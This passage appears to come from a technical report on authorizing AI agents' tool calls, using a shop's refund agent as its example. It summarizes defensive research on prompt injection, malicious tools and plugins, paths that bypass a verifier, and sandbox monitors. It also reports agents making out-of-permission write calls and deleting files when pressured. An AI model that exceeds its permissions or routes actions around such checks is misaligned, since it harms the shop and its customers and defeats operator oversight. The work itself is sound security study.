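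*C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent).

The verifier can't list every possible call, so it compares the child token with its parent limit by limit. The child may name only tools that the parent names. For a tool with limits, the child must restrict exactly the same arguments, each at least as tightly. Any call that satisfies the child's limits then also satisfies the parent's. The verifier repeats this comparison along the chain, so the last token can permit only calls that the order system permitted.

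A child token with a limit of 20 euros passes this comparison, as does one for exactly 30. A child token for orders 4471 and 9920 fails, and so does one that drops the amount limit or expires a minute later than its parent. The comparison also rejects some harmless tokens. For example, a child that allows "10 or 20 euros" is narrower than a parent that allows up to 50 euros, but the draft has no rule for comparing a list of values with a range, and the verifier must refuse any pair without a rule. Niyikiza calls this comparison the novel part of the design and reports that formal verification of its rules is still in progress.

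Each child token also contains a hash of its parent. Without the hash, a runtime that held two tokens for order 4471, from two separate complaints, could derive a child from the first and present it under the second. The amounts might still be within limits, but the child would still be accepted even if the shop had revoked the first token.

Attenuation limits each derived token separately, so it doesn't limit their combined spending. The runtime could derive two 30-euro tokens from the 50-euro token, and each would be narrower than its parent although together they allow 60 euros. Prakash's budgets are also ceilings for individual tokens. Prakash's verifier checks only that the declared budget isn't negative, and control of total spending is left to the runtime. The shop can limit the total by charging every refund to the original token's identifier, whichever derived token the agent presents.

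### Checking one call

Niyikiza's draft gives a verification procedure that needs no network connection. The steps below follow it, with the shop's revocation list and budget added.

1. Parse the model's output into a tool name and arguments, and refuse anything malformed. The draft compares tool names as exact strings, so `Issue_Refund` does not match `issue_refund`.
2. Put the call in canonical form, meaning one agreed sequence of bytes for each possible call. The draft's method sorts the argument names and writes every number in one way, so that 30 and 30.0 give the same bytes.
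3. Check the signatures and the delegation chain. The first token must carry the signature of a trusted issuer, and each later one the signature of its parent's holder. Each child must also contain its parent's hash, stand one level deeper and stay within its parent's limits and lifetime.
4. Check expiry, holder and revocation. The holder proves possession of its private key by signing a short statement for this call, the call proof, which contains the token's identifier, the tool name, the exact arguments, the time and a fresh identifier. The verifier refuses a proof that it has seen before and any chain that includes a revoked token.
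5. Compare the tool, the resource and every argument with the last token in the chain.
6. Reserve the amount from the budget.
7. Execute the call from the canonical form that the verifier checked, not from the model's original text.
8. Record the outcome, and turn the reservation into spending or release it.

An attacker may have written the token, so the verifier must not trust it until the signature has been verified. The draft recommends a limit of 64 KiB for a token and 256 KiB for a chain. It requires the verifier to check each signature before reading the token's fields, except for an initial check of the identifiers for duplicates. The verifier also rejects tokens whose header gives the algorithm as "none" or names one that doesn't suit the key, because otherwise whoever wrote the token could choose how it is checked.

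The order of the checks before the reservation doesn't affect the verdict, because any failure means a denial. The reservation comes after them because it changes the budget, and a forged token shouldn't be able to use up a valid token's budget.

Comparing canonical bytes shows whether two texts describe the same call, but not which object the call will reach. A file path inside a permitted directory can still lead outside it through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Niyikiza's example path limit removes `.` and `..` from the path before comparing it, and would miss such a link. The draft makes the tool responsible for finding the correct resource. So for files, the verifier should resolve the path to the actual file, and the tool should open that same file without looking up the name again.

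When the verifier and the holder's key are in the same process, the call proof mainly prevents repeats and mix-ups, since hostile code in that process may also be able to use the key. The proof gives more protection once the token travels to another agent or server, because someone who copies the token in transit can't use it without the key.

### What a signature proves and what needs live state

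A valid signature proves that someone with the order system's private key approved these exact fields, and a valid chain proves that nobody widened them afterwards. The call proof ties the holder's key to one call. With a clock, the verifier can check whether the token has expired. But signatures can't show whether the shop has cancelled the token, how much the agent has spent or whether a call proof has already been used. These can change from one call to the next, so the verifier needs current records.

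In AgentCap, the policy engine signs the fixed claims, and the gateway combines them with current information about revocation and the remaining call budget. For a delegated token, the gateway checks revocation at every step of the delegation chain and doesn't reuse an earlier "valid" result.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested such records with 500 financial requests, each acceptable by itself. A checker without memory approved all 500. A version that used the same scoring but kept a history let only 2 run without human involvement, began escalating after 3 actions and refused after 11. The test's design favours the version with a history, because the only thing wrong with the requests was their repetition, which a checker without memory can't detect. The shop has the same problem, since each of ten 50-euro refunds looks harmless by itself.

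Fernandez also found that a badly chosen record causes errors. An earlier version counted requests per agent, so frequent harmless requests in one context could lead to refusals in an unrelated one. The revised version counts separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. But when several agents worked on one resource, each got two approved actions, so ten agents would get 20 in total. A refund budget should therefore be tied to the order's token and shared by all the agents that use it.

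Revocation also needs live state, though short token lifetimes make revocation less necessary. Prakash recommends tokens that last under an hour and leaves full revocation to a later version of the protocol. The shop's token lasts ten minutes, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy but still allows time for many refunds. A verifier in the runtime can check the token's identifier against a local revocation list on every call, provided the order system can update the list promptly.

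### The refunds worked through

The order system has just issued the token, and the agent has spent nothing. The support agent then proposes these calls, one after another:

| Call | Spent before it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 euros on order 4471, with call proof A | 0 euros | Allow | Every check passes |
| 80 euros on order 4471, with call proof B | 30 euros | Deny | The amount is above the limit of 50 for one call |
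| 30 euros on order 4471, with call proof A again | 30 euros | Deny | Call proof A authorizes a single refund and has been used |
| 30 euros on order 4471, with call proof C | 30 euros | Deny | 30 + 30 = 60, which exceeds the budget of 50 |
| 20 euros on order 4471, with call proof D | 30 euros | Allow | 30 + 20 = 50 |

The budget would have stopped the repeat of proof A anyway, but only because of the amounts involved. If the first refund had been 20 euros, a repeat would have brought the total to only 40, and the customer would have received the money twice. While a token is valid, Prakash's protocol doesn't stop such repeats itself and relies on protections in the network connection. Niyikiza's draft requires verifiers to store the identifiers of used call proofs for any tool where a repeated call would do harm. If the shop runs two copies of its runtime, both must use the same store.

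A repeated call may come from the retry routine rather than an attacker. If the payment provider completes the refund but its reply never arrives, the routine must check the first request's status with the provider. If it instead obtained a fresh call proof for the same refund, the repeated refund would pass the replay check, and only the budget could prevent a double payment.

If two refunds of 30 euros, each with its own call proof, arrive at the same moment for an unspent token, a simple verifier can approve both. For each call, it reads the amount spent, adds the new refund and compares the sum with the 50-euro limit. If it reads 0 both times, it finds each refund within the limit, and both run. The shop then pays out 60 euros, although each comparison was correct for the amount read.

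The remedy is to make the comparison and the reservation a single indivisible operation. With a database, the verifier can do this in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
   SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 3000
 WHERE token_id = '01a11605-2b80-7c31-9d4e-5f60718293a4'
   AND spent_cents + reserved_cents + 3000 <= 5000;
```

The database applies simultaneous updates to the same row one after the other. For the first call, 0 + 0 + 3,000 is within 5,000, so the verifier reserves 30 euros. For the second, 0 + 3,000 + 3,000 exceeds 5,000, so the update changes no row and the verifier denies the call. If *S* is the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved and *B* the budget, every successful reservation leaves *S* + *R* ≤ *B*. Completing a refund only moves its amount from *R* to *S*, so spending can't exceed the budget as long as the tool pays exactly what the verifier reserved.

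If the provider rejects the refund, the runtime releases the reservation. If the provider doesn't answer, the runtime keeps the reservation until someone establishes whether the money moved, because releasing it early would free budget for another refund while the first might still go through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe how the gateway counts simultaneous calls, so an integrator would need to test that before using AgentCap's budget for payments.

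### Binding an approval to the exact call

The 80-euro refund may still be justified, perhaps because the kettle cost that much. The support agent can pass the request to a colleague with authority to approve it. A general "yes" in the chat would be unsafe, because the model could then propose a different amount or order under the same approval.

The colleague's approval should therefore produce a new token that fixes both arguments, the order at 4471 and the amount at exactly 80 euros. The token has a budget of 80 euros and expires after a few minutes. If the model later proposes 85 euros, the comparison fails. The approval screen should show the arguments from the canonical call, not the model's description of them, so that the colleague approves what the tool will do. The refund uses up the budget, so the approval can't authorize another.

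Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested the difference between an approval and a grant, which is a recorded permission for a particular user, resource and operation. Liu's experimental runtime, the Handle-Capability Protocol (HCP), refused a risky operation that had an approval but no grant. It waited when the operation had a grant but no approval, and went ahead when the operation had both. A comparison system that only asked for confirmation before each call let through the operations that had no grant.

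### Eight rules for the surrounding runtime

A correct token check can fail if the code around it supplies the wrong user or resource. Liu set out eight invariants, rules that must hold on every call:

| Invariant | In the shop |
|---|---|
| A tool's description has no authority | A description that tells the agent to email customer data authorizes nothing |
| An approval can't replace a grant | A colleague's click doesn't permit a refund that no token covers |
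| The provider decides which resource a call concerns | The order system, not the model, determines which order the call will affect |
| The user is tied to grants, tasks, stored results and log entries | One customer's session can't use another customer's token |
| An operation with restricted scope needs a matching grant | A refund needs authority for that user, order and tool |
| Moving data needs permission at both ends | Emailing an order record needs the right to read it and the right to send that kind of data |
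| Denials leave evidence | The log shows who asked for the 80-euro refund and why the verifier refused it |
| Session and protocol state are explicit | A call before initialization, or with the wrong protocol version, fails |

Liu then wrote ten attack cases, two in each of five classes: poisoned tool descriptions, confused deputies, excessive permission, data moved to the wrong place, and errors in session state. All ten succeeded against a baseline that only connected the model to tools. Six succeeded against a second baseline with common precautions, including warnings about suspicious descriptions, identity checks and a confirmation for each call. None succeeded against HCP, which also kept complete evidence of each denial.

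Without grant matching, HCP would have let six attacks succeed, and without the approval check, two. Without denial logging, no attacks would have succeeded, but the evidence would have been missing in all ten cases. Liu designed each case to cross a particular boundary that HCP enforces, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as written, but not how well HCP would withstand attackers who choose their own methods.

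In a later, larger version of the test, Liu added a separately written gateway that enforced the same eight rules using the same permission information. The gateway and HCP both stopped all 18 attacks. The protection therefore came from the rules and the permission information, and a team could get it without adopting HCP.

### Attack tests that ask whether the check has a bug

Prakash ran 600 synthetic attacks on the Agent Identity Protocol, and it rejected every one. Scripts ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, including calling a tool outside the token's scope, presenting an expired token and altering a character of the token. Repeating a deterministic check on the same kind of input adds little information, so the result is closer to six passed tests than to 600. An ordinary JWT check rejected four of the six kinds. It missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without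 a stated purpose, but ordinary JWTs have no rules about either.

None of the attacks tested the hardest part of the shop's problem, because none reused a valid token before it expired or overspent a budget through several valid calls. Prakash acknowledges that the tokens alone don't prevent either. The verifier runs as middleware at the tool server and receives the token in a header with each request, so it can't check a tool that the runtime executes itself. A verifier inside the runtime could read the same tokens.

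Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, examined an external gate for agents that can delete files. The gate ran in 1,350 sandbox trials, and in 750 of them it rejected forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model received them. It also refused all 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope, including 34 that used symbolic links and would have passed a check of the path's text alone.

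The count of 83 attempts doesn't show that models often propose forbidden deletions. Leong measured how often they do in tests without the gate, and the rate depends heavily on which deletion calls are counted. Over 14,294 trials with varied prompts on 29 hosted models, the average rate was 1.21% under the rule Leong fixed in advance. It was 12.9% under a broader rule, chosen after seeing the results, that also counted deleting a parent directory, and 20.2% when any deletion call counted. One fixed attack text produced rates between 40% and 100% on vulnerable models. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, in which Leong withdraws the first version's interpretation of its main results. The corrected version comes with no code or data.

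No trial produced a deletion outside the token's scope. The gate resolves each path and passes the call on only if the path lies within that scope. If that code is correct, no forbidden deletion can happen, whatever call the model makes. Leong therefore calls the trials a test of functional correctness, not an estimate of resistance to attackers who adapt. Such tests can reveal flaws in the gate's implementation, and a separate set of 473 attacks found one, which Leong then patched.

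### Tests that count the cost to ordinary work

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because a verifier that denied every call would pass all these attack tests. They used two benchmarks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases.

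| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |

AgentCap's most useful check here is on where an argument came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, the policy engine refuses to issue a token. In the shop, that check could refuse order 9920 if the number appeared only in an email. Some attacks succeeded because the policy didn't protect the relevant argument or left an untrusted field unlabelled. Others asked only for a particular text reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

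Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves before running the tests, basing them on the tools and the descriptions of the users' tasks. They didn't adjust the policies to the attacks, but a real shop can't read its customers' requests in advance, so it would probably block more legitimate work.

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each denial, and by default the third denial in a row removes all the agent's permissions. An attacker who can't steal money might still disable the support agent by planting text that makes it propose three forbidden refunds.

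Liu's later tests with live models show why a low attack rate needs to be compared with the rate without the check. In one study, none of the three models attempted the attacker's goal in 209 scored sessions, even without controls, so the absence of attacks can't be credited to the controls. The models did make other calls outside their permissions. Without controls, 57 such write calls went ahead, while HCP denied 93 in the sessions that used it. The denials also reduced task completion, from 68 of 69 ordinary sessions without controls to 59 of 67 with HCP.

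### Harm within the token's limits

A harmful call still runs if it falls within the token's limits, as the injected second refund on order 4471 would. Niyikiza lists this among the threats the draft leaves to other controls, such as rate limits and monitoring.

Leong measured the same weakness in 42 trials in which an agent with a valid token was pressured to delete files the token covered. The deletion went through in 31 of them. Liu found that secrets could leak in the same way. When an agent had permission to write to a file or send to a web address, HCP let it include a secret in the text, just as a runtime without controls did. HCP can instead keep the secret in its own store and give the model only a reference to it. In Liu's tests, this prevented the leak unless the model already knew the secret or the label marking its source as sensitive was missing or wrong.

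An issuer can limit the possible damage by granting less. If the customer asks for 30 euros, the order system can issue a token for one refund of exactly 30 euros, so an attacker who succeeds with an injection can get no more than that. Narrower tokens also lead to more denials and more requests that a colleague has to handle. The shop's tolerance for this depends on how much a wrongful refund costs it, which a verifier cannot work out from the token.

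## Finding tool calls and side effects that the verifier does not see

A verifier can pass every test of its token checks and still miss a refund issued without going through it. A separate test must therefore check whether every tool call reaches the verifier. That test also has to cover effects, such as money leaving an account or a file disappearing, because one permitted call can have many effects and some effects involve no tool call.

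### Declared calls and actual effects

Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool, `make_label`, which runs a script to produce a return label for the kettle. The model proposes a label for order 4471, the verifier finds a matching token, and the dispatcher starts the script, then only waits for the result. The script can read files, open network connections and start other programs (child processes). The verifier does not see these steps because none of them is a tool call. If someone has altered the script so that it also sends the customer list to a stranger, the log still contains just one permitted request for a label.

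*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested an attack of this kind on a coding agent. The agent had a tool called `validate_patch`, which checked a patch as advertised but also deleted a system file containing group passwords. Two defences that read only the conversation and the tool calls let the tool run. A third avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one. Another defence monitored operating system events and recognized the deletion, but killed the process only after the file was gone.

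A token check would also have allowed `validate_patch`, since its name and arguments were valid. The gap between a call and its effects is small for a tool like `issue_refund`, if the shop wrote it and it sends a single request to the payment provider. The gap is widest for a shell or an interpreter, because its effects depend on the program it is given.

### Paths that can miss the dispatcher

Five kinds of path deserve attention in any agent runtime:

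| Path | Why the dispatcher can miss it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | The framework may start them from its own code | Route them through the dispatcher or switch them off |
| Plugins | A plugin's code may run when the framework loads it, before any tool call | Load only reviewed plugins, and run their tools in separate processes |
| Sub-agents | A second agent may have its own loop and tools but no verifier | Give it the same dispatcher and a narrower token |
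| Scripts and child processes | The dispatcher sees the start but none of the later steps | Limit the process through the operating system |
| Tools run by the model provider | The provider runs them on its own servers, so the runtime may see only the result | Switch them off, or record their effects as uncovered |

Provider-run tools, such as a web search that happens while the model writes its answer, are the hardest to control because nothing on the shop's machines can check the call before it runs. The shop can only decide whether to enable the tool and what data to send to the model.

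*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a runtime for software agents in which built-in, plugin and MCP tools share one registry and one permission gate. Yu notes that tools with different checks can have equivalent effects, so a gate should report which paths it covers. A sub-agent in Metis receives a copy of the gate and a shortened list of tools. In a test, these protections blocked a sub-agent's unauthorized action and hid five tools it could have used to escape its limits. When Yu removed both protections, the action went ahead and the tools were visible.

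Yu also compared the gate's decisions with the expected ones in ten cases across five ways of invoking a tool, and all ten matched. The sample is small, and the test did not cover what the tools did afterwards. Metis relies on each tool to declare correctly what permission it needs, and Yu does not claim that tools have no hidden side effects.

### Effects during a pause or after a cancellation

A call can also pass through the dispatcher and take effect when the operator believes it has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All except CrewAI can pause for approval before an action.

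In all five, the pause stopped only the branch it occurred in. If another action was due in the same step, it ran while the person was deciding, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. When the run resumed, both versions of LangGraph also repeated an action from before the pause. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the run appeared cancelled to the caller.

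Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks likely to trigger the problem. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. Khan's test program placed the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action ran every time a model proposed the triggering combination of calls. The total therefore measures how often models proposed that combination on these tasks.

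The combination was much rarer in ordinary customer-service tasks. Khan examined 71 batches of calls from GPT-4o and Claude that included a consequential action, and none also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o proposed two or more consequential actions together, the more dangerous case, in 9 of its 52 batches.

In the shop, the model might propose the 80-euro refund and an email confirming it in the same turn. Even if the framework's pause fails, the refund can't go through without the colleague's approval, because that approval creates the token that covers it. But the email has its own authorization, so the customer could receive it before the colleague has decided. Metis avoids this by settling every pending question in a batch of calls before it starts any of them, and the shop's dispatcher could do the same.

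Cancellation needs a later check because the tool may already be running. Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool must consult immediately before its external action. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides. It blocks any action that was rejected, repeats one already released, or comes from a cancelled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action ran during a pause.

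Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes 22 lines of Python, but Khan says the real work of integration is finding every tool that needs to be connected. Khan also used formal methods to verify a model of SoundGate's rules. Those proofs show that SoundGate gives the right answers, but they can't show that every tool calls it.

### The no-bypass condition

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state this requirement in a form that developers can test. Their runtime, SpecHarness, turns written task requirements into checks on an agent's actions and results. For a protected action *a*, they consider every available path *p* that can produce an equivalent effect, written *p* ~ *a*. The action is closed if

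for every *p*: *p* ~ *a* ⇒ Governed(*p*, *a*) or Denied(*p*).

Governed means the path goes through the authorization check for *a*, and Denied means the path fails. In the shop, a bank transfer that pays the customer 30 euros has the same effect as a 30-euro refund, whatever the tool is called. The transfer must therefore go through the verifier, or the agent must be unable to make it. A single path that is neither governed nor denied breaks the condition.

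Li and colleagues mapped the tools, wrappers, subprocess interfaces and file stores that their agents could reach, and then ran 1,628 stress tests. The tests found 11 bypasses:

| Kind of test | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access, malformed requests, wrong token scope and stale tokens | 880 | 0 |
| Subprocesses | 132 | 4 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Alternate paths | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback paths | 176 | 2 |

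Testing only bad tokens and malformed requests would have found none of these bypasses. The overall rate of 0.7% is not an estimate of risk, because Li and colleagues chose the cases and an attacker can use the same bypass repeatedly.

The SpecHarness paper excludes the affected paths and surfaces from its no-bypass claim. Of 250 mandatory requirements, 110 (44%) qualified for a check that prevents a violation. For the other 140, SpecHarness isolates the action and checks its result before accepting it. That works for a file that the agent can correct, but a check after a refund comes too late. If the shop can't put a check before every irreversible effect, it should remove the unchecked path or withhold that ability from the agent.

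The claim also depends on the map. Li and colleagues exclude undeclared external channels, effects outside the environment they can observe, and failures of the trusted components.

### Auditing the support agent

The shop can apply the condition in four steps.

1. List each protected effect as a change in the world, such as "money leaves the account". A list of tool names would leave out effects that have no tool.
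2. Find every path that can produce the effect. It helps to work backwards from what the effect requires. A refund needs a payment key and a connection to the provider, so the shop looks for every process, settings file and account that has either. Khan offers a program that searches code for direct calls to listed functions, but it misses calls that a program assembles while running and calls inside third-party packages.
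3. Mark which paths pass through the dispatcher. In a test environment, the shop sets the verifier to deny everything and tries each path. Any effect that still occurs took another route.
4. Close the remaining paths, and test each one with a harmless stand-in, such as a connection to the shop's own test server. The attempt should fail because of the intended control, not because the test server happened to be down.

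With the label tool included, the audit might produce this table:

| Protected effect | Path | Passes the dispatcher? | Closure and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves the account | `issue_refund`, from the main loop or the retry routine | Yes | With the verifier set to deny, the provider's test account receives no request |
| Money leaves the account | The label script or a program it starts | No | The process has no payment key and no network access, and a test connection fails |
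| An email reaches a customer | `send_email`, from the main loop, the nightly job or the complaints agent | Yes, if all three use the shared dispatcher | The shop repeats the deny-everything test for each |
| Order data leaves the shop | The label script or a program it starts | No | The process can read only the order it needs and has no network access |
| Order data leaves the shop | A web search run by the model provider | No | The shop leaves the search switched off and checks the settings of each request |

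The model provider also receives some order data in every request, because the model needs it to answer the customer. Checks on tool calls don't prevent this, so the shop has to decide which data to include.

The audit can miss a path that nobody thought of. Once the agent is in use, the shop can compare the provider's list of refunds with the dispatcher's log. If the agent and staff use separate payment keys, a refund made with the agent's key but without an "allowed" entry in the log points to an uncovered path. This comparison finds the problem only after the money has gone, but it doesn't depend on the shop's map of paths. The shop should repeat the whole audit when it adds a tool or plugin, or updates the framework, because each change can open a new path.

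### What a monitor outside the agent can see

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) objects that a monitor at the dispatcher sees only the actions an agent declares, and not what a script does when the agent writes and runs one. The paper argues that complete mediation then becomes an assumption about how the agent is set up, not a property of the monitor. The bypasses in SpecHarness's tests support this objection, because its designers were looking for such paths and still had to exclude some.

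Hempel and colleagues propose Kairos, which runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and uses a monitor to check file and network operations as they leave it. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all produce the same kinds of operation at that boundary, so Kairos doesn't need a list of the agent's tools. Hempel and colleagues claim that no effect leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile. They assume that the monitored channels are the only ways out, and that the host machine and the monitor work correctly. They also treat the connection to the model provider as internal, so Kairos wouldn't see the effects of a tool that the provider runs on its own servers.

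The dispatcher has information that a monitor at the boundary must infer. When the refund tool opens a connection, the dispatcher can link it to `issue_refund` on order 4471, for this customer and under this token. Kairos can read the request, because its network proxy decrypts traffic, and it has access to the user's task. But it must infer where the order number came from and whether the refund serves that task. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that Kairos can't trace a value that an agent has deliberately disguised.

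Kairos's results depend heavily on this inference. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. It held doubtful operations while the agent continued working on a provisional copy, then asked a language model to judge them using later evidence. A stricter version that refused everything the written policy couldn't approve stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

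The shop's order system puts the order and the amount the agent may refund in the token, so much of what Kairos leaves to a language model is already decided. But Kairos covers the label script, which the token check doesn't. The two approaches can be used together, with the verifier deciding which calls may run and the operating system preventing the tools from doing anything else.

### Closing the difference with operating-system controls

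Operating-system controls can close a path even when a developer has forgotten it. One such control, egress control, limits where a process can send data. Khan built two versions for Linux. One places the process in a network namespace, a separate view of the network in which it can reach only programs in the same namespace, including SoundGate. The other uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, to block connections to any address except SoundGate's.

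Neither version covers files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. For these, Khan added seccomp, a Linux filter on the system calls a process can make, and Landlock, which limits the folders it can write to. The resulting set of measures ranges from developer discipline to enforcement by the kernel:

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Every tool that the developer connects | Any tool that the developer forgets |
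| Search of the code | Direct calls to listed functions | Calls assembled at run time and third-party code |
| Separate network namespace | All network traffic from the process | Files, shared memory and local messages |
| eBPF connection filter | Network connections and messages to other addresses | Files, shared memory and local messages |
| seccomp, with Landlock for folders | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | File reads, and tools that exploit a flaw in the kernel |

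In Khan's test, an unconnected tool wrote a file, opened a local socket and created shared memory when nothing confined it, but all three attempts failed under the seccomp filter. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool and wrappers are the only control, the tool runs unchecked and nobody notices. Kernel controls make it fail with an error the first time it tries a blocked action, which gives the developer a reason to fix it.

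A process that can connect only to SoundGate can't reach the payment provider, and SoundGate returns a verdict without making the payment. The shop would therefore need a component outside the confined process to send approved refunds. It is simpler to give each tool its own process and limits. The refund process can connect only to the payment provider, the email process can connect only to the mail server, and the label script can't connect to anything.

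These limits have to cover every channel a process can use. A filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet names, controls only one channel, so it is not complete mediation by itself.

Khan's results leave several gaps. The kernel controls work only on Linux, and Khan didn't test hosted agent platforms, because they offer no local runtime to examine. SoundGate can't help if an attacker controls the person or system that approves actions. It also treats each external step separately, so if someone approves a payment authorization and later rejects its capture, the authorization remains in place.

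### Deriving system limits from the tool call

Fixed limits suit the shop because its tools have predictable needs. A coding agent may have a legitimate reason to use the network in one task, such as installing a package, and none in the next. AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's proposed system, therefore decides which system calls to allow while the agent is working. Before each tool starts, the runtime sends AgentBouncer the tool's name and description and the model's latest response, including the reason for the call. AgentBouncer already has the user's task. It then intercepts the tool's system calls before the kernel executes them, and a separate proxy handles network requests.

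AgentBouncer applies preset rules to common cases, such as running a trusted system program. For other operations, a language model assesses whether the operation is safe and how necessary it is for the task. The less necessary it seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. AgentBouncer stores each decision for the rest of the run and can extend a permission to everything inside a folder. When it refuses an operation, the tool receives an ordinary permission error and can often continue. In the `validate_patch` attack, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and the agent still finished its task.

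Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a code repository whose tests trigger the attack. Of these 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against an unsupervised agent and 10.59% against one supervised by AgentBouncer. Without attacks, the supervised agent solved 72.94% of its tasks and the unsupervised one 71.47%, and AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added an average of 47 seconds per task, which matters less when a coding agent is working alone than when a customer is waiting in a chat.

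About 36 of the 340 attacks still succeeded, and a language model's judgment can't guarantee that the next one will be blocked. The model's stated reason for a call is also weak evidence, since an injection may have shaped it. But AgentBouncer shows that a low-level monitor can use information from the dispatcher if the runtime passes it on. A token verifier could pass on the limits that the issuer signed, which are firmer evidence.

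In *AgentKernel* (not the Python library agent-kernel), Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a closer link between the two levels. They point out that a hook can inspect a tool's parameters but can't control the system calls that follow, so a child process may exceed what the hook approved. The operating system can control those calls but doesn't check what the data means. An injected instruction in a tool's response is well-formed data that breaks no system-call rule, and a write to a permitted file looks the same whether its content is sound or poisoned.

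AgentKernel would translate the permission for a tool call into limits on system calls. It would enforce these limits with eBPF and by monitoring the tool's process and all its descendants. If a script makes a label for order 4471, the limits might let it read one order record and write one PDF, but deny network access to the script and every program it starts.

Zou and colleagues offer an architecture and a security analysis, but list no measurements among their contributions. The translation is likely to be difficult, because someone has to work out which system calls each permitted tool call needs. Limits that are too tight would break the label script when a library update makes it read another file, but loosening them too far would leave room for misuse. For `issue_refund`, the operating system could restrict the process to the payment provider's address, but the verifier would still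 have to check the order number and amount before the tool starts.

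## Protecting the verifier from the code it runs beside

Even when every tool call reaches the verifier, other code may be able to change the memory, keys and policy files it relies on. The verifier described so far is a module in the runtime's process, alongside the model client, the plugins and perhaps some of the tools. Whether this is safe depends on what an attacker can do in that process.

### What code in the same process can change

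An operating system gives each process its own address space, a range of memory that other processes normally can't read or write, but it puts no such barrier between modules in the same process. In Python, for example, any module can import another and replace its functions while the program runs. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes how code can defeat a check in its own process by skipping it, replacing it or changing its verdict. These attacks work even if the check has no bugs, because the attacking code has the same privileges as the check. A signed token doesn't help if a plugin can call the refund function without presenting one.

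A language model has no such access, because it exchanges only text with the runtime. If an argument contains the words "the verifier is switched off", the dispatcher treats them as a string. Model output can alter the verifier only if the runtime or a tool turns it into running code, or writes it to a file that the runtime later loads. A shell tool runs model output as code by design, and a runtime can do so by mistake, for instance by evaluating an argument as a Python expression instead of parsing it as data.

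### Four adversaries

Prompt injection gives an attacker the least power. If the agent's tools can only look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, the attacker can do only what the agent's tokens already permit.

A malicious tool or plugin inside the runtime's process has the access that the model lacks. It may be malicious from the start or become so in an update. NVIDIA, which publishes software for running agents, describes every third-party skill an agent installs as "an unreviewed binary with filesystem access". If the shop installed a malicious plugin for formatting addresses, the plugin could raise the 50-euro limit in memory. It could also copy the payment key and contact the payment provider itself.

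An agent may also be able to run arbitrary code under the runtime's user account. That code starts in a separate process, so it can't overwrite the verifier's memory as directly as a plugin can. But operating systems grant most permissions to user accounts, not individual programs, so the code can usually read and change any file the runtime can, including the policy and often the runtime's own program files. Many systems also let one of a user's programs attach a debugger to another, which would give the code access to the verifier's memory. The damage can outlast the tool call. NVIDIA gives the example of an altered copy of `python` or `node` in a folder of user programs, which could help an attacker stay on the machine or escape a sandbox.

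On a compromised host, an attacker who controls the operating system or its administrator account can read any process's memory, set back the clock so that expired tokens look valid, or restore an old copy of the budget database. The shop can then rely only on protections on other machines, such as limits that the payment provider applies.

The table shows which guarantees of an ordinary in-process verifier hold against each adversary. "Fails" means that the attacker can break the guarantee, though not every attacker will.

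| Guarantee | Misled model | Malicious plugin in the process | Arbitrary code as the same user | Compromised host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls outside the token's limits don't run | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The policy and the issuer's public key stay as the operator set them | Survives | Fails | Fails if that user can write the files or debug the runtime | Fails |
| Nobody can forge tokens, with a shared secret | Survives | Fails | Fails if that user can read the key or debug the runtime | Fails |
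| Nobody can forge tokens, with the issuer's private key on another machine | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New log entries are accurate | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the runtime copies each log entry to another machine as it writes it, the entries from before the attack stay trustworthy.

### Who can read, forge and replace keys

With an HMAC, a plugin that reads the verifier's key once can forge tokens from then on. Every verifier with the same key will accept them, even after the shop removes the plugin, until the shop changes the key everywhere.

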